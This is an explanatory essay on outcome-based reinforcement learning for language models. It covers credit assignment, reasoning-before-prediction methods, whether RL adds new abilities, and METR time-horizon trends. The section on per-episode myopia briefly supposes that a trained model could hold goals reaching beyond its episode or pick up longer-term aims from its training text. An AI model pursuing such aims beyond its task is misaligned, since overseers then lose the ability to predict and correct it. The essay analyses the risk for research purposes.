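In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model writes a whole answer, a program or a person judges it, and training makes the tokens of good answers more likely. A word can therefore become more likely because of what it led to. Multi-token prediction, by contrast, scores a model on text that somebody else wrote. Since OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, developers have commonly added outcome-based training after pretraining, mostly with mathematics and programming problems, because a computer can check the answers.

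### How the reward reaches the first word

Let x be a question, y the answer the model writes and R(y) the reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training tries to raise J, the average reward over all the answers the model might write. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[(R(y)-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where b is a baseline, usually the average reward. The sum runs over all T tokens of the answer, and the same factor, R(y) − b, multiplies every term. The first token of a 5,000-token proof therefore gets exactly as much credit or blame as the last.

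In the earlier two-word example, a model matched its documents by writing A 60% of the time and B 40%. Suppose the finished answer is right one time in ten after A and always after B. The average reward is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46. The expected gradient on B's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is 0.4 × (1 − 0.46) = 0.216, and the gradient on A's score is −0.216. Pretraining would leave both scores unchanged because they already fit the documents. Reinforcement learning raises B's score only because answers are right more often after B than after A.

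If the same one of A's ten followers is always right, training also makes that follower more likely, but the gradient on its score is only 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054. So at first the model mostly learns to avoid A, and only secondarily to choose the right follower after it.

*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that next-token training can be viewed as a special case of reinforcement learning on the model's own samples. In this view, the model samples one token and gets a reward of 1/p if it matches the true token, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and zero otherwise. The model samples the true token with probability p, so the two factors cancel and the average gradient equals that of the ordinary loss. Pretraining then consists of trillions of one-token episodes, and outcome-based training makes the episodes longer.

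Rewarding the whole answer makes the training signal much noisier. If only one token in a 2,000-token answer mattered, the other 1,999 get the same credit. An irrelevant token turns up about as often in wrong answers as in right ones, so its gains and losses cancel in the long run, but this takes many answers. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers. If 4 out of 16 are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every answer is average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

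Several methods try to assign credit more precisely. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), L2T cuts a chain of reasoning into segments and rewards each segment for the information it adds. Another method, ArCHer, estimates the value of each whole message in a dialogue before adjusting the tokens within it.

### Where foresight stops paying

The reward covers one episode, which ends when the model submits its answer. If an agent learning to repair software writes a test in the first few minutes and the test prevents a mistake an hour later, training will reward writing the test. If the agent also leaves notes that would help with the next task, training won't reward them, because the next task is a separate episode with its own reward. This restriction to a single episode is the per-episode myopia that Hubinger thought was hard to check.

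Training on outcomes takes into account how each token affects what comes later in the same attempt, or episode. If the model uses tools, those effects include the changes its commands make to the files and web pages it reads next. The maximum length of an episode therefore limits how far ahead training can directly reward a plan. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model from DeepSeek, the limit was 32,768 tokens for most of the training and 65,536 at the end. A habit that helps only after 100,000 tokens would have to develop from habits that help sooner.

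The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's goals will stay within the episode. Krueger and colleagues found that learners that put no weight on the future still cooperated with their future selves once an outer loop copied the most successful learners. A model may also have picked up longer-term aims from the human-written text it was trained on.

### Thinking before each prediction

habryka wanted to optimise a model over many tokens without leaving prediction for human approval, and he had trouble finding a suitable loss. But in passing, he and dxu discussed a scheme that avoids the problem. The model writes a chain of thought, the last character of its output counts as its prediction of the text, and reinforcement learning rewards it if the prediction is right. It can then take as long as it needs over each prediction. The real document remains the standard, while the thoughts can be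 whatever helps.

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues had just tried something similar in *Quiet-STaR* (2024). They trained Mistral 7B, an open model, to write a short thought after every token of ordinary web text. They rewarded a thought if it made the next several tokens of the actual text more probable than the other thoughts at that position did. Without any training on the test questions, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on school mathematics and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions. Both final scores are low by today's standards, but the training signal came only from the web text.

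Two methods from 2025 differ mainly in the reward. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes several different chains of thought for the same position and ends each with a guess at the next token. A guess that matches the document earns a positive reward, and any other earns zero. *RLP* (2025) instead measures how much the thought helped:

$$r = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

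Here c is the thought, and the second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the same model that predicts the next word without the thought. Suppose the next word in a detective story is "glove". If a thought raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.30, the reward is 1.79. If the thought lowers the probability to 0.02, the reward is −0.92.

The difference matters when several continuations are plausible. In the two-word example, a model rewarded for exact matches is right 60% of the time if it always guesses A, but only 52% of the time if it guesses A and B in their true proportions. Training would therefore teach it to guess A every time. The logarithm in *RLP* is a proper scoring rule, so it still favours probabilities that match the true proportions.

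In both methods, the model learns to choose the words of a thought based on what they lead to. This makes it an n-token reasoner in habryka's sense, but only within the thought. The document continues with the true next token regardless of what the model predicted, so the model still has no incentive to steer the text. A model trained this way might learn to work out what a murderer is planning before it predicts the next sentence, without learning to plan its own story.

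The methods take a lot of compute, though. If a model generated a 100-token thought before each of the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training text, it would generate 1,500 trillion tokens. Developers can reduce this by having the model generate thoughts only where the next token is hard to predict, but computing a reward for every position in a large pretraining dataset is still computationally demanding.

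### How much training does it take?

habryka guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might teach a model to restate its problem before it drops out of the context window. There seems to be no published test of that particular habit, but several experiments show how quickly training can spread a useful habit that a model already has in some form.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives the cleanest example. The task is again parity, here for lists of 50 bits, and the training texts either state the answer at once or work through the bits first. When few texts worked through the bits, transformers trained only on next-token prediction failed on new lists. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final token then improved them rapidly.

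A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 10% of the texts write out the steps and always get the answer right, while the rest answer immediately, which the model can imitate only by guessing, and its guesses are right half the time. A model that reproduces this mixture is right 55% of the time. The expected gradient on the score for writing out the steps is 0.1 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.045. It grows as the model writes out the steps more often, until it does so in half of its answers. The model has already learned from the texts how to count bits, so it only has to learn to do so every time.

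In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single school problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The answer used for training was 12.8, although 12.7 is closer. The model's score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached with a training set of about 1,200 problems. However, all but 8.6 points of this gain came from learning to present answers in the expected form. The model also answered the one training problem many thousands of times.

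In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues showed that a model can improve substantially even when its rewards are random. A related Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gained 29.1 points on the same 500 problems when rewarded for right answers, and 21.4 points when rewarded at random. They attribute the gain from random rewards to a quirk of the training algorithm that strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. This model often reasoned by writing computer code, which suited the problems, and training made it do so more often. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this habit, gained little or nothing from random rewards. Results from Qwen models alone are therefore poor evidence of how much a model learns from the reward.

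Large gains have so far taken a lot of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model with only pretraining and was rewarded for correct answers and for following a simple format, with no examples of good reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers.

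The model can learn only a limited amount from those answers, because a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information. A thousand verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, as much as 125 typed characters, and 5.3 million carry at most about two-thirds of a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. That may be enough for a model to learn which of its existing methods to use, and when, but it can't be enough for a model that hasn't read any chemistry to learn the subject. habryka's guess is therefore plausible for a simple habit, provided that the pretrained model sometimes restates its problem.

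### Old ability or new?

If a model never makes a certain move, it can't get a reward for it. With two options, the gradient on B's score is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_B - r_A)$$

where p is the probability of B, and the two r's are the average rewards after each option. For p = 0.4 this gives the 0.216 from before. For p = 0.001 it gives 0.0009, and for p = 0 it gives nothing, however good B might be. This is the reason to suspect that reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining has put in.

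Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning gives models reasoning abilities that their base models lack. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given many. The base models could already produce the trained models' successful reasoning with reasonable probability. Results were similar across six popular reinforcement learning algorithms.

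The two-word example shows how a model can get better and narrower at the same time. Suppose two questions look alike to the model. A works one time in ten on both, while B always works on the first, as before, and never on the second. Training has mostly used questions of the first kind and has raised the probability of B from 40% to 99%.

| | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, first question | 46% | 100% |
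| Before training, second question | 6% | 98% |
| After training, first question | 99% | 100% |
| After training, second question | 0.1% | 6% |

Training nearly doubles the average success rate on the two questions for a single attempt, from 26% to 50%. But it lowers the average chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, from 99% to 53%.

Critics of the test say that many attempts give a weak model too many chances to guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 blind guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also right, and the trained models then stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. The objection applies less to programming, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass the tests. Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern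 in programming as in mathematics.

A second reply is that the training was too short or too uniform. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some of these tasks where its base model failed no matter how many attempts it got. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if it follows a curriculum that changes the difficulty of the problems over time.

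A curriculum would help because the model can solve short problems often enough to learn from them. If the base model gets each step right 10% of the time, it will solve a one-step problem once in ten attempts but a six-step problem only once in a million, which is too rare for training to build on. If practice on short problems raises the rate to 90% per step, the model will solve 53% of the six-step problems. Mixed difficulty helped models with graph search for the same reason.

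In principle, the base model could already produce the six-step solution, but with a probability of one in a million, so nobody would have got it by asking. Much of the disagreement is about when to say that a base model already has an ability. dxu's view was that if a little fine-tuning brings out a dangerous ability, one may as well say that the base model had it. That seems reasonable for a habit the model shows in one answer out of ten, but less so for a skill that takes millions of answers and a well-designed sequence of problems to build, even if every piece of it came from pretraining.

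Pretraining matters a great deal on either view. *Diversity or Precision?* changed the pretraining loss so that models would spread their probability more widely or concentrate it more, then applied reinforcement learning to each. The more concentrated models were the better starting point, even though more varied models would try more things. Models can also be trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, which is called distillation, and Yue and colleagues found that this gave them reasoning patterns they had lacked.

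### Subgoals, checks and second attempts

Outcome training should favour moves that help a model through a long problem but that published text tends to leave out. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues looked for four of them: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the goal. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, to make 56 from 3, 8, 12 and 15, a player can notice that 56 is 8 × 7, then set the subgoal of making 7 from the other three numbers, which can be done with 12 − (15 ÷ 3).

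Gandhi and colleagues gave two models with three billion parameters the same reinforcement learning. Qwen 2.5 reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 3.2 only about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen often checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers first trained Llama on a few examples of these behaviours, it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as those with correct ones, so Llama had needed to learn the habit of checking and trying again.

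This is good evidence for both parts of habryka's view, that a pretrained model may well lack a helpful habit and that only a little training is needed to supply it. But Qwen shows that a model can also have such habits before reinforcement learning starts, presumably because its training text included worked solutions with false starts. People do write down some of their false starts on forums and in lecture notes, if not in journals.

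*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks whether planning and execution develop separately. It collects phrases that typically guide a solution, such as those that announce a deduction, open a new case or return to an earlier point, and counts every token in them as planning. All other tokens, including calculations and formatting, count as execution. On mathematics problems, training seems to have had two phases. The models first became reliable at individual operations, then improved mainly through changes in the planning phrases. A method called HICRA therefore concentrates credit on planning tokens, whereas GRPO spreads it evenly.

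This order makes sense. While a model gets one calculation in five wrong, a better plan hardly affects the final result, so good and bad plans get similar rewards. However, counting phrases is a rather crude method. The curves kept their shape when the researchers varied the list of phrases, but a model can write "let me try another approach" and then repeat the old one. To show that the phrase guides the solution, one would have to change or remove it and see whether the rest of the answer changes, as researchers have done with planned rhymes.

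Outcome training also seems to teach models mostly to plan in writing. In the Tele-Lens experiments, even the model trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning showed no early sign of a parity answer. This would be expected if the reward depends only on the final answer and writing more tokens adds little penalty, because training then puts little pressure on a model to do without intermediate results that it can write down.

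### How long the tasks have become

Most of these experiments used problems that take a person minutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how models do on longer ones. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

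The figures below come from METR's January 2026 release, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and its later updates. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent values by up to 20%, so the January values for the newest models are somewhat too high.

| Model | METR's estimate from | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | January 2026 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | January 2026 | 1 hour |
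| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

When METR added the last model, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lower estimates are also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The range is wide because METR's task set has few very long tasks, and METR had to estimate how long many of those would take a human.

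A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. Models usually work several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a day and a half, because METR compares models with people who are new to the project, and its tasks are self-contained with clear criteria for success. But METR does require the parts of a task to depend on each other, so a thousand unrelated one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The horizon is therefore a reasonable, if indirect, measure of whether a model can keep working toward a goal.

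However, the same multiple of task length can mean very different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early part of the rise in the table may look more impressive than it was.

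METR has since published results from November on longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), relaying press reports on this update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is loose because most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

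habryka had feared that training on outcomes would bring "an enormous capability spike". METR's original estimate for the years since 2019 was one doubling every seven months, or a factor of about 3.3 a year. A doubling every 3.6 months is a factor of ten a year. That is a large acceleration and it coincides with the growth of reinforcement learning, but so far it looks more like a steeper slope than a spike. In early 2026, the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of the computing budget and can't keep growing faster than the rest. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

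The measurements don't show how much of the rise comes from outcome training, because the systems METR tests combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and all three improved over the same years. In its 2025 paper, METR attributed the longer horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. As the arithmetic of small error rates showed, greater reliability alone can lengthen a horizon a great deal, even if the model looks no further ahead. Recovering from mistakes is closer to what habryka thought pretraining couldn't teach.

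### Tasks without a clear score

If outcome training is behind much of the progress, models should do worst where outcomes are hard to score, and this seems to be the case. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises results from METR's November set, which includes a few tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, METR placed Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

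Figures from inside companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the institute's standard for its employees.

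Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from company data that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in practice. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart are more than 30 times as long. The gap suggests that a model that can complete a benchmark task of a given length can't necessarily carry out a plan of that length in other settings. It doesn't show that models fail to plan, because an 80% standard is stricter than a 50% one and real tasks depend on company knowledge that a model may not have been given.
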